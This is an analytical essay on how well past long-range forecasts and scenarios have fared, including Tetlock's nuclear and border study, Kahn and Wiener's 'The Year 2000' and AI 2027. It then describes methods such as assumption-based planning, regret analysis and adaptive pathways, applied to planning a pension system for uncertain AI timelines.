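RAND's review of forecasting observes that no single AI milestone has so far changed policy dramatically. ChatGPT is perhaps the best candidate for an exception. After its release, governments paid far more attention to AI risk, and Britain held a summit and set up a safety institute, but most pension rules, school curricula and infrastructure plans continued much as before. Many AI timelines nevertheless imply that governments will act once a sufficiently impressive system arrives.

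Part of the reason may be that each new system is somewhat better than the last, and people get used to it before the next one appears. Attention can also fade after governments have acted. In some Intelligence Rising games, players took strong action on safety early and then moved to other goals, as if they had dealt with the problem.

A crisis might have more effect than a milestone, as Smith and colleagues expect, because governments are under more pressure to respond to deaths and power cuts than to a test score. But governments that wait for a crisis before acting will have to choose under the conditions that the exercises recreate, with little time and no trustworthy account of what the AI system can do. The European officials in the FlowGPT exercise wanted agreed thresholds for this reason, since these would have let them start responding instead of debating whether the crisis had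 begun.

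## How past long-range forecasts and scenarios turned out

Whether a government can safely wait for events before acting depends partly on how well people have predicted past events. Evidence about long-range forecasts is scarce, because someone has to write down a precise forecast, wait decades and then check it.

### A 25-year test

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the most direct test of the slow-structure assumption. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and other highly educated people which countries would become nuclear powers over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked which borders would change. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reported the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

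The study had 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock counted 4 of the 1988 group and 11 of the 1997 group as nuclear experts because they had worked or published on the subject. Nine of the 1997 group qualified as experts on borders. A country counted as a nuclear power only if it had declared itself one and carried out at least one test explosion.

Tetlock and colleagues chose nuclear and border cases where change was slow but possible, and left out implausible ones such as a nuclear-armed Iceland. Over 25 years, 37 of the 42 nuclear cases and 31 of the 40 border cases did not change. Assuming no change was therefore right most of the time, but it missed the changes in the nuclear status of India, Pakistan and North Korea, and the war between Russia and Ukraine.

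The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. The table compares the forecasters with a rule that gives every change a probability of zero.

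| Subject and horizon | Assume no change | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over 25 years, the nuclear experts had less than half the error of the no-change rule and clearly beat the non-experts. On borders, both groups beat the rule, but expertise made no difference.

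Scores get worse over longer horizons partly because there is more time for things to change. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), the same researchers' reply to commentators, therefore measured how well forecasters separated the cases that changed from those that did not. The measure is the chance that a case that changed was given a higher probability than one that didn't, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Nuclear experts' scores fell only from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25, and non-experts' from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, accuracy dropped from 0.86 to 0.75.

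The experts' advantage shows in the forecasts for individual countries. On average, they gave India, Pakistan and North Korea each a 71 to 75 per cent chance of becoming a declared nuclear power within 25 years, while non-experts gave them 51 to 54 per cent. Non-experts gave higher probabilities than experts did for Taiwan, Saudi Arabia and Iraq, none of which built a bomb. The experts' worst false alarm was Iran, at 52 per cent.

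The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that expertise helps most when causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everybody knows them, an explanation Tetlock and colleagues found convincing. A nuclear weapons programme needs particular technology and a government with a strong motive, whereas borders change for many different local reasons. AI probably has elements of both. The supply of advanced chips depends on a few factories that specialists can study, while a country's political reaction to mass layoffs seems to depend more on local causes, as border changes do.

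### Adding up risk over time

The study also tested whether forecasters understood how risk accumulates. If an event has the same probability f in every period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A 10 per cent risk in every five-year period becomes 41 per cent over 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵). Most people who gave at least 10 per cent for the first five years raised their estimates for longer periods by less than this formula implies. Nuclear experts came closest to it. A ministry that hears "only 10 per cent by 2031" could easily underestimate the risk by 2051 in the same way, although the risk from AI may not stay constant.

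A good record on slow changes can also hide a weakness, because people who dismiss a rare catastrophe will look like the best forecasters until it occurs. In 1997, the nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5 per cent, and non-experts put it at 13 per cent. No such attack happened, so the experts scored better, but Tetlock and colleagues calculated that they would have scored worse than the non-experts if one had.

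The scoring rule affects the penalty for giving a low probability to a catastrophe that then happens. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gave it 1 per cent scores 0.98 and one who gave it 10 per cent scores 0.81, a fairly small difference. Under a logarithmic score, −ln(f), where f is the probability given to the catastrophe, they score 4.6 and 2.3, so the more dismissive forecaster does twice as badly. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring when the aim is to avoid missing disasters. An organisation that wants early warning of an abrupt AI transition has the same reason to use it.

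The study has serious limitations, which the researchers acknowledge. The groups were small, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The answer scale had no option between zero and 10 per cent, and 65 per cent of all answers were zero. The researchers also picked questions that gave forecasters a fair chance. The results show that some people can forecast some slow changes 25 years ahead, which many sceptics had thought impossible. They do not show that anyone can do the same for AI.

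### Why most old forecasts are hard to grade

Tetlock's study is unusual because most people who make long-range forecasts never set them up to be checked. Luke Muehlhauser looked for better evidence on behalf of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He found little he could learn from, as he explains in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019).

Vague wording is the most common problem in checking past forecasts. In 1964, forecasters expected automation to have produced "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests, or that only played chess, would count. By contrast, a 1972 forecast of carbon dioxide levels is easy to check. It predicted that the air would contain 380 parts per million in 2000, and the true figure was about 370.

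Even a precise forecast can be hard to check years later. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the count depends on where each city's boundary is drawn, and the available sources had no figures for exactly 2000. Forecasters have also rarely stated their confidence, which makes their record hard to judge, because getting half of their predictions right is a good result if they claimed 50 per cent confidence but a poor one if they claimed 90.

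Muehlhauser found few comparisons between past forecasts and a simple alternative, such as extending the old trend or polling educated people at the time. Without such comparisons, nobody can tell a skilled forecaster from one who predicted easy things. Most forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate, since even the best-known studies had no plan to check their forecasts. When one method did better than another, the studies were seldom designed to show why. Muehlhauser was unsure how closely the past exercises resembled his organisation's forecasting. He commissioned a new study, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, but found its results hard to learn from too.

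Many statements about AI have the same faults. For example, there is no agreed test for the claim that "AI will transform the economy by 2040", so a planner who hears it in 2026 should ask what the forecaster would accept as proof that it was wrong.

### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, one of the founders of scenario planning, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener. The book listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each prediction from 1 (a remarkable success) to 5 (a baffling failure). He counted a prediction as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

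Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that about 45 per cent of the forecasts passed. Experts gave the best ratings to predictions about business computers, satellite broadcasts, lasers and cheap worldwide communication. They gave some of the worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Andy Hines, who coordinates a foresight programme at the University of Houston, later graded the same list and found that 49 per cent of the innovations had clearly arrived and another 25 per cent had come close.

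Kahn and Wiener were much more confident than these results justified. They gave no exact probabilities for their 100 "very likely" innovations, but Muehlhauser worked out a minimum from their separate list of 25 "less likely" ones. Kahn and Wiener described the "less likely" innovations as even bets, give or take a factor of five, or roughly 17 to 83 per cent, so each "very likely" innovation should have had a probability above 83 per cent. If they had given all 100 a probability of 90 per cent, their Brier score would have been 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have received for giving every prediction 50 per cent.

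The forecasts' accuracy varied a great deal by field. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that about 80 per cent of the predictions in computing and communications were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. He argued that the sustained fall in computing's cost and rise in its power were already visible in 1967 and made long-range forecasts possible. The economist John Kay drew a similar contrast in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He argued that anyone who had extrapolated the pace of change in materials, transport and medicine from 1966 would have expected far more change than happened. Electronics was the only large field in which they would have expected too little.

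This is mildly encouraging for AI forecasts, because AI depends on the same falling cost of computing. But Albright could tell which trend was reliable because it had already lasted another 33 years. Airliners had also been getting faster for decades, and a planner in 1959 would have had trouble telling which trend was about to end. Kay also points out that people did not want some technically possible innovations, such as fully automated department stores.

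*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of the American predictions it examined had come true or were coming true. Experts were barely more accurate than non-experts. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which is a reason for caution when using forecasts of AI capabilities to predict employment.

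Wise also found that predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change, whereas in Tetlock's study most things stayed the same. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two researchers sampled differently. Tetlock drew up a list of countries and borders in advance. Wise could only collect predictions that people had made, and people rarely predict that something will stay the same unless others expect it to change.

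### How official studies have done

Before writing the 2012 edition of *Global Trends*, the US National Intelligence Council commissioned academics to look for blind spots and biases in the four earlier editions. According to the council's *Track Record of Global Trends Works*, one of their criticisms was that the reports had assumed the United States would remain at the centre of world affairs. The Washington Examiner's *The World of 2030* reported that the review concluded earlier editions had foreseen the direction of change but underestimated its speed.

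Some of the forecasts were less accurate than that description suggests. The same article notes that the first edition, written in about 1997, confidently predicted that North Korea would be transformed within 15 years. The Washington Times (2012) reported that another passage, written before the attacks of September 2001, warned of terrorism against American military and diplomatic facilities abroad but did not mention al-Qaeda or an attack at home. The Christian Science Monitor's *Shaping the world of 2030* adds that the Council admitted it had paid too little attention to new ideologies.

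Intelligence agencies rarely check how often their estimates are right. According to *Assessing estimative accuracy*, the American agencies had never done so systematically. They grade how analysts write reports, and they investigate famous failures, but those failures are not a representative sample of their estimates.

Population projections are easier to check. In 1980, a US government study projected that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.15 billion, so the projected total was about 3 per cent too high. The study overestimated growth since 1975 by nearly a tenth, but the error in the total was smaller partly because most of the people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1975. This is one projection, not a systematic record, but it is consistent with the case for treating the number of older people as the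 most reliable part of a long-term plan.

*Global Trends* underestimated the speed of change, while Kahn and Wiener overestimated it in most fields. A planner therefore can't correct for past mistakes by moving every forecast date in the same direction.

### The short record on AI

AI forecasters have made many predictions, but few can be scored yet. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Without resolved forecasts, nobody can check whether events given a 20 per cent chance happen about 20 per cent of the time.

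In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts. Most of the predicted dates were still in the future, so this did not prove the experts wrong, but it suggested that their knowledge of AI did little to help them predict the date. Forecasts about borders may be a better comparison here than forecasts about nuclear weapons, because nobody knew which technical steps would lead to human-level AI.

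Short-term forecasts have begun to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that recent results on AI benchmarks suggest the median expert on its panel substantially underestimates progress. This is weak evidence that the panel's dates for AGI are too late, because a system can do very well on a benchmark and still fall short of the Institute's demanding definition of AGI.

*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, estimated that AI had progressed in 2025 at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. A later check put the figure nearer 75 per cent. The project deserves credit for publishing a scenario that could be graded and then grading it, but a score from outside graders would be more convincing.

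Those percentages can be turned into new dates if the ratio is assumed to stay the same. The story came out in April 2025 and placed one event in December 2027, 32 months later. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, the event would take 49 months and happen in May 2029. At 75 per cent, it would take about 43 months and happen in November 2028. Even a fairly large error in pace therefore delays the event by only 11 to 17 months, which hardly matters to a pension planner. But the ratio may not stay the same, because AI systems in the story speed up their own development. A year of progress before that feedback becomes strong is a poor test of whether it will happen.

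The expert panel predicted slower progress than occurred, and the group known for early timelines predicted faster progress, so consulting only one of them would have misled a government about the near term. This does not mean that the truth about 2040 lies halfway between their forecasts.

### Testing the OECD's lowest case

In software, AI had already passed the plateau in the OECD's "Progress Stalls" trajectory by February 2026, when the task horizon reached 12 hours. In the next trajectory up, "Progress Slows", Hobbs and colleagues describe AI in 2030 as handling clearly defined tasks of "hours or days". The best systems had therefore begun to match that description four years early.

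However, a system that succeeds only half the time at a 12-hour task still needs someone to check its work, like the AI systems in "Progress Stalls". AI could also stall at a higher level. Anyone who keeps the scenario should raise the plateau and state the new level, because if they quietly raised it each year, no amount of progress could count against the scenario.

A scenario that starts at today's level is unusually easy to disprove, because any clear improvement contradicts it. Hobbs and colleagues did not assign the trajectory a probability, so its early failure is weak evidence about their skill. But it shows that the low end of a range can become outdated in the several months a paper takes to reach its readers.

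### How the British scenarios changed

The Government Office for Science openly revised its scenarios. By 2026 it no longer seemed likely that AI would disappoint outright, and "Slow Burn" replaced "AI Disappoints" as the most cautious scenario.

The team kept most of its framework after deciding that the five critical uncertainties from 2023 still captured the main things it didn't know. It separated out labour displacement, added the more favourable Augmented Growth, moved constraints such as chip supply from the uncertainty about ownership to the one about capability, and rewrote all the supporting evidence. The 2023 team had therefore asked mostly the right questions, but its sense of the range of answers had become outdated.

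This looks a little like the finding that the *Global Trends* writers did better on direction than on speed. The comparison is loose because the British team had not claimed that any scenario would happen. Replacing "AI Disappoints" is risky because people tend to give recent experience too much weight. A safer revision would have kept a scenario with less AI progress, even if experts found it unlikely.

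The revision also shows that scenarios can have a short useful life, since the next set appeared only 14 months after the first.

### Scoring something that was not a prediction

Scenario writers can fairly object to being scored like forecasters. The National Intelligence Council describes *Global Trends 2040* as a framework for thinking about several futures, not a specific prediction. At most one of its five scenarios could come true, so it makes little sense to score each as true or false.

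Scenario studies that disclaim prediction can still contain forecasts. Kahn and Wiener denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, yet they called 100 innovations very likely. The Government Office for Science says its scenarios are not predictions, but one of its key findings is that AI capabilities will continue to increase. Readers can check these forecasts. They can also check any development that occurs in every scenario, since the writers offer no alternative to it.

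Another test is whether the real outcome fell within the scenarios' range, but a wide enough range always passes. The OECD's four trajectories run from almost no further progress to AI that broadly surpasses people, so they would be hard to prove wrong as a set. That breadth may accurately reflect the uncertainty, but it does little to help a minister choose what to prepare for.

Statisticians handle this trade-off with a score that penalises both width and misses, so lower is better. For a range that should contain the truth 80 per cent of the time, the score is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Suppose one team expects between 30 and 90 per cent of British firms to use AI in 2030, and another expects between 50 and 60 per cent. The first team scores 60 whether the outcome is 55 or 70 per cent, because both fall within its range. The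 second scores 10 if the outcome is 55 per cent, but 110 if it is 70 per cent.

Before anyone could score scenario teams on their ranges, the teams would have to state how often they expect the actual outcome to fall inside them. They would not have to assign a probability to each scenario, which most of them object to doing. If they gave a single figure for the whole set, readers could tell after several editions whether a team's ranges are usually too narrow.

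Scenarios are meant to improve decisions, and they can do that even if none of the futures they describe happens. A health department might discover in a workshop that its hospitals could not operate without one software supplier, and fix the problem before an ordinary power cut exposed it. To measure that benefit, somebody would have to record the department's plan before the workshop, the changes it made afterwards and what those changes achieved. The best evidence would come from a comparison with similar departments that had not held a workshop, but a government that values the exercise will be reluctant to leave half its departments out.

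## Planning methods that do not need an agreed date

The track record of past forecasts gives planners little reason to rely on any single date for transformative AI, and the range covered by a set of scenarios can become outdated within months. Officials still have to pass laws and sign contracts. Some planning methods let them start with a plan rather than a forecast and ask what would make the plan fail, what could replace it, and how long replacing it would take.

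A hypothetical pension reform shows how the methods differ. In the imagined country, workers need 35 years of contributions, levied on their wages, to get a full state pension. Pensions rise by at least 2.5 per cent a year under a triple lock like Britain's. The government is rewriting the rules for people now starting work, some of whom will still be drawing pensions in the 2090s.

### Stress testing

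A stress test takes a draft policy and puts it into each of several scenarios. The Government Office for Science recommends the method for its AI scenarios, and in practice it comes down to five steps:

1. State what the policy is meant to achieve.
2. Take one scenario and ask which of its features would help or hinder the policy.
3. Work out who would gain and who would lose.
4. Note what officials would have to start, stop or change for the policy to succeed.
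5. Repeat this for the other scenarios and look for changes that keep recurring.

The pension rules work well in Augmented Growth, where wages rise and most people keep their jobs. They work badly in Transformation Economy, where displaced office workers move into lower-paid work such as care and hospitality or find no work. These workers pay less in and build up fewer years towards a pension. The Government Office for Science warns that without economic reform this future could combine growth with falling prices and tax revenues. If wages and prices stood still for ten years, the annual increase would still raise pensions by 2.5 per cent a year, or 28 per cent in total, while the levy that pays for them raised no more than before.

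The ministry can find this flaw without knowing when the job losses would happen. The date affects how much the flaw would cost, but the remedy is similar whether the losses come in 2032 or 2045.

Britain's health department took the same approach when it adapted the scenarios. It asked the same questions about each future, including what would happen to patients, staff and fairness, so it could compare the answers. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry to check whether the futures were credible and what they left out.

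### Backcasting

Backcasting starts from a future that people want and works back to the present. Planners describe the outcome, ask what must have been in place shortly before it, and repeat the question until they reach something they could do this year. They also separate the steps they control from those that depend on others.

The pension ministry might want nobody over 67 to be poor in 2060, however much of their life they spent in paid work. By 2055 the pension would need a source of money other than wages. Parliament would have to pass a new tax before then, and the tax authority would first need reliable records of who earns what from capital. The ministry could ask for better records now. If AI arrived ten years early, the steps would have to happen faster, but mostly in the same order.

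*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a day of backcasting on AI that RAND and the Long Run Institute held in Washington in June 2024. The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. The organisers gave them two hopeful futures set in 2045. In one, AI supports local production and direct democracy. In the other, people who have enhanced themselves with AI live in harmony with people who have not. The participants had to explain how the world got there, including the key actions between 2025 and 2030 and the surprises that helped or hindered.

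They also studied three historical cases: machines that replaced workers, electricity and growth, and the American monopolies of the late nineteenth century. The organisers hoped history would keep the discussion realistic and remind people how different the present is. The case on workers covers the "Engels pause", a period of early industrialisation when Britain's economy grew but real wages hardly rose, so a pension funded from wages would have missed most of that growth.

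The workshop produced fairly general policy ideas, such as more flexible regulation and closer attention to monopoly. Most participants already had ties to RAND or the institute, and no comparison group did the exercise without the history, so the workshop can't show whether the history helped. Lempert and colleagues recommend designing future workshops to test this and letting participants write their own futures. Backcasting also has a built-in bias towards good outcomes, so a ministry that used nothing else would have a plan only for the future it wants.

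### Assumption-based planning

Assumption-based planning looks for the beliefs that a plan can't do without. RAND developed it for the US Army, and Dewar (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, gave an early account of it. In a later book of the same name, Dewar divides it into five steps:

1. List the assumptions behind the plan, including those nobody wrote down.
2. Find the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would need major changes without it, and vulnerable if a plausible event could break it within the planning horizon.
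3. Choose signposts, which are observable signs that a vulnerable assumption is failing.
4. Design shaping actions, which help to keep the assumption true.
5. Design hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

For the pension rules, the second step might look like this.

| Assumption | Load-bearing? | Vulnerable before 2068? |
|---|---|---|
| The number of pensioners stays close to the projection | Yes | Only slightly |
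| Most people earn wages for about 35 years | Yes | Yes |
| Wages keep roughly their present share of national income | Yes | Yes |
| People apply for pensions through the current website | No | Yes |

The two assumptions about wages need the most attention. A useful signpost for working lives would be the number of contribution years people have built up by age 30, because a collapse in junior hiring would show up there decades before it affected pensions. As a shaping action, the government could cut the taxes that make employing a person more expensive than buying software. As a hedge, it could pass a law crediting displaced workers with some of the contribution years they lose.

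Under Dewar's method, the ministry only has to decide whether an assumption could plausibly fail, which is easier to agree on than how likely it is to fail. This is also a weakness, because nearly any assumption could plausibly fail over forty years. If the ministry had twenty vulnerable assumptions and money for only three hedges, it would need at least rough odds to decide which assumptions to hedge against.

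### RAND's eight AGI scenarios

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) applied some of this thinking to AGI. They define AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, which is a higher bar than being able to do most economically useful work. They assumed that AGI is possible and would transform the world. After reading the existing research, they drafted scenarios and revised them based on 26 interviews with AI researchers, former policymakers and other experts on geopolitics. They chose scenarios for their potential impact rather than their probability.

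The scenarios combine two questions: how many actors lead the development of AGI, and who gains power from it. Neither question needs a date.

| Who gains power | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| America's adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Neither | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
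| Nobody, because development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The most useful part of each scenario for planners is the discussion of its assumptions. "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", for example, assumes that AGI makes enough money for private companies to keep investing and that developers can keep the systems under control. America's allies also have to cooperate on chip exports, because the United States does not control the whole supply chain. Finally, technical leadership has to bring lasting power, which Pavel and colleagues consider uncertain because a country that copies quickly might get most of the benefit.

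Comparing scenarios shows which assumptions matter most. In Cold War 2, AGI is so expensive to build that only large companies and states can afford it, and the United States and China end up roughly level. In The Wild Frontier, it is cheap, so criminals and political extremists have it too. A government that relied on export controls for chips would therefore be assuming that AGI stays expensive. A small laboratory matching the leading systems on a modest budget would be a signpost that this assumption was failing. Another assumption is whether defence keeps up with attack. In the coalition scenario it does, so the United States and its allies can spread the technology widely. In The New '90s, attack has the advantage, and the US government takes direct control.

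The Corked Bottle includes a warning about treaties. After a serious AI accident, countries agree to restrict AGI and open their data centres to inspectors. Verification is patchy, so the United States and China both keep working on AGI. The treaty also depends on the accident happening before the technology has spread beyond the countries that sign.

Pavel and colleagues say assumption-based planning inspired their study, which does not complete all five steps. They use the method to look for signposts, and they mention some possible shaping actions, such as informal talks between American and Chinese experts. They make no specific policy recommendations, so a government would have to design most of the shaping and hedging actions itself. They also acknowledge that most of their interviewees were AI experts, who may have paid more attention to technical factors than to others. Every scenario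 assumes that AGI is possible and transformative, so the scenarios can't be used to test a plan against AI that falls short of this.

### Robust decision making

A robust strategy is a plan that does acceptably well across many futures, though it may not be the best in any of them. Robust decision making uses computer models to look for such a plan. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes presented the approach in their 2003 RAND book on the next hundred years. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) explains that the method runs a model hundreds or thousands of times to see how each plan performs across plausible futures. A conventional analyst instead runs the model with the most likely values and picks the best policy for that forecast.

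The analysts first agree with officials on the goals, the policies to compare, the uncertain factors and the model that connects them. They use the model to test each policy under many combinations of those factors. Then they look for the conditions that the failures share, change the policy to deal with those conditions, and repeat the runs. Finally, officials compare what each version would cost and which failures would remain.

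Suppose a pension ministry simulates 2,000 futures in which transformative AI arrives at any time from 2028 to 2070, or never. Growth, birth rates and wages' share of national income also vary. The pension fund runs out of money in 400 of these futures. In 350 of them, wages' share falls by more than eight percentage points and the government takes more than six years to introduce a tax on something other than wages. The ministry can now ask whether it could introduce such a tax within six years, without first agreeing on when transformative AI will arrive.

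As with counts of scenarios, 400 failures in 2,000 runs do not amount to a 20 per cent chance of failure. The results also depend on the model. If its equations tie employment to output, no number of runs will produce an economy that grows without workers. Pavel and colleagues place their study within RAND's wider work on deep uncertainty, but they used interviews and written scenarios instead of a model. That was probably reasonable, because the subject has so few reliable equations.

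### A worked example of regret

Regret is one way to compare plans without probabilities. It is the difference between a plan's cost in a given future and the cost of the best available plan in that future. The costs below are invented and cover both preparation and the damage from being unprepared.

| Plan | AI arrives early | AI arrives midway | AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare fully now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
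| Wait | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Prepare in stages | 15 | 7 | 4 |

The lowest costs in the three columns are 10, 7 and 2. Subtracting them gives the regrets.

| Plan | Early | Midway | Late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare fully now | 0 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait | 40 | 1 | 0 | 40 |
| Prepare in stages | 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

A cautious ministry would prepare for transformative AI in stages, because even in the worst case this plan would fall less far short of the best choice than the other plans could. Staging is the best plan only if AI arrives neither early nor late, but it is close to the best whenever AI arrives.

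Probabilities give the same answer over a wide range. Let p be the chance of early arrival, and split the remaining probability evenly between midway and late. The expected costs are:

- preparing fully now: 10
- waiting: 5 + 45p
- preparing in stages: 5.5 + 9.5p

Staging is cheapest whenever p, the probability that AI comes early, is between about 1.4 and 47 per cent. People who disagree strongly about AI timelines could therefore agree on the plan, as long as they accepted the cost figures. Waiting is cheapest only if early arrival is almost certainly not going to happen, and preparing fully now is cheapest only if it is at least about as likely as not.

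This result depends on the later stages starting in time. If the warning comes too late, staged preparation might cost 45 in the early case instead of 15. The largest regret for staging then rises to 35, and preparing fully now becomes the best option by that measure, with a largest regret of 8. The range of probabilities over which staging has the lowest expected cost shrinks to between about 9 and 11 per cent.

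In reality the ministry would not know whether the warning would come in time, so the choice between staging and preparing now can depend as much on the quality of the signposts as on the AI timeline. If the chance of early arrival is 20 per cent, staging has the lower expected cost only when the warning has at least a 57 per cent chance of coming in time.

Under the largest-regret rule, adding a plan that the ministry rejects can also change its choice between the other two. Suppose somebody adds a crash programme that costs 5 if AI arrives early and 30 otherwise. Its largest regret is 28, so the ministry would not choose it. But its low cost in the early case raises the regret of staging there from 5 to 10, so the ministry would now choose preparing fully now, which has a largest regret of 8, over staging. Officials who use the rule should check how the answer changes when they add or remove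 plans, especially if somebody with a favourite plan drew up the list.

### Adaptive policy pathways

Staged preparation needs a method for deciding when each stage should begin. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described one in 2013, using water management in the Dutch part of the Rhine delta as an example. A sea barrier might work until the water rises by half a metre, which could happen in 2070 or in 2120. Engineers can plan around the half-metre rise and update the expected year as they measure the sea level.

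Planners identify the conditions under which each action would stop meeting its goal, and which other actions could then replace it. They draw the possible sequences as branching routes, like a metro map. They choose a first action that keeps good routes open, decide what to monitor, and set a trigger early enough to prepare the next action before the current one fails.

The pension ministry could draw this route.

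| Action | Stops working when | What has to be ready next |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the wage levy, and credit displaced workers with lost years | Wages have lost 5 points of national income | A levy on profits |
| Add a levy on profits | Too few people can build up 35 years even with credits | A pension based on years of residence |
| Pay pensions by residence from general taxation | Total tax revenue no longer covers them | A wider change to taxes and benefits |

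When officials can't agree on when transformative AI will arrive, they should give extra weight to actions that leave more options open. A cheap action that does not prevent others qualifies. A promise that pensions would always depend on wages would limit later choices, because workers would plan around it and a later government would struggle to break it.

### How early the warning must come

Dewar's book includes a part on linking signposts to warning times, and AI shows why that link is so important. Suppose a government wants 24 months' notice before AI systems can complete tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, or four working weeks. If the task horizon doubles at a steady rate, the trigger is:

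trigger = 160 hours ÷ 2^(24 ÷ doubling time in months)

| Doubling time | Doublings in 24 months | Where the trigger must sit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8 | 38 minutes |
| 4 months | 6 | 2.5 hours |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 15 hours |
| 12 months | 2 | 40 hours |

Officials who set the trigger at 15 hours because they expect the horizon to double every seven months would get less than 14 months' notice if it doubled every four. If progress were speeding up, they would also tend to overestimate the doubling time, because they would be estimating it from earlier, slower progress. Delays in testing and publishing results reduce the notice further. If the horizon doubled every four months, a three-month delay would mean lowering the trigger from 2.5 hours to about 1.5.

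A trigger set early can go off too far in advance. If progress slowed to one doubling of task length every 14 months, a trigger set at 2.5-hour tasks would go off seven years before AI could complete 160-hour tasks. Few governments would keep a team on alert for that long.

The Government Office for Science cites a figure of 12 hours for February 2026, already far beyond the 2.5-hour trigger. From there, AI would reach 160-hour tasks in about May 2027 if the horizon doubled every four months, or in about April 2028 if it doubled every seven. Even at the slower rate, it would have passed the 15-hour trigger by about May 2026. A government that wanted two years' notice and had not begun to prepare by that date was late on either assumption.

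Adaptive plans therefore fail when conditions change faster than planners can respond. The Centre for Future Generations notes that the EU's AI Act took over three years to pass and will be hard to amend. To give 36 months' notice at a four-month doubling time, the trigger would have to be set at about 19 minutes, when AI was still too weak for most parliaments to see a reason to act. The Centre also worries that early rules could lock institutions into the wrong course. Laws that let officials change the details later would help with both problems but would give parliament less control.

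Task horizons measure capability, not adoption, so a pension fund would not lose its revenue on the day a system's task horizon passed 160 hours. A pensions ministry has more time to respond than a security ministry, but it also takes longer to do so.

### Matching policy to evidence

Sarma and colleagues address this difference by advising governments to base different policies on different evidence. Security policy should respond to demonstrated capabilities, so officials need access to leading systems before release and the skill to evaluate them. Officials should also plan for the shorter plausible timelines, because RAND's researchers think being caught unprepared would be far worse than building evaluation teams too soon.

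They argue that innovation policy should continue whatever the timeline. Research programmes, training and computing infrastructure take years to produce results, and funding that stops and starts with every new forecast wastes money. They are right about the waste, but the timeline should still affect what governments fund. A programme that trains AI researchers over ten years would be worth much less if AI could do most research within five years.

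Policy on jobs and education can respond to measurable effects, such as displacement, wages and productivity. RAND adds the condition that governments have to build the means of responding in advance. Better unemployment insurance, retraining schemes and benefits that follow a worker between jobs take years of legislation and administration. Retraining might not help much if AI quickly automated a wide range of office work, because there might be too few new jobs to train for.

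The three policy types overlap. A system that can run a cyberattack on its own can probably also do the work of many programmers, so the same test result could matter to a security agency now and a labour ministry a year later. RAND also suggests tracking five areas together, which reduces the risk of misreading any one imperfect measure: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, the automation of AI research, economic value, investment in computing power, and abilities that matter for national security.

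### The costs of preparing too much or too little

Sarma and colleagues describe both sides of a dispute about how far governments should go in preparing for transformative AI. Supporters of early preparation argue that preparing too late would be worse than preparing too early. If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s and governments were not ready, dangerous systems could spread without safeguards and regulation could become chaotic. If governments prepared early and it did not arrive until 2050, they would have built expertise and monitoring sooner than necessary, but both would still be useful.

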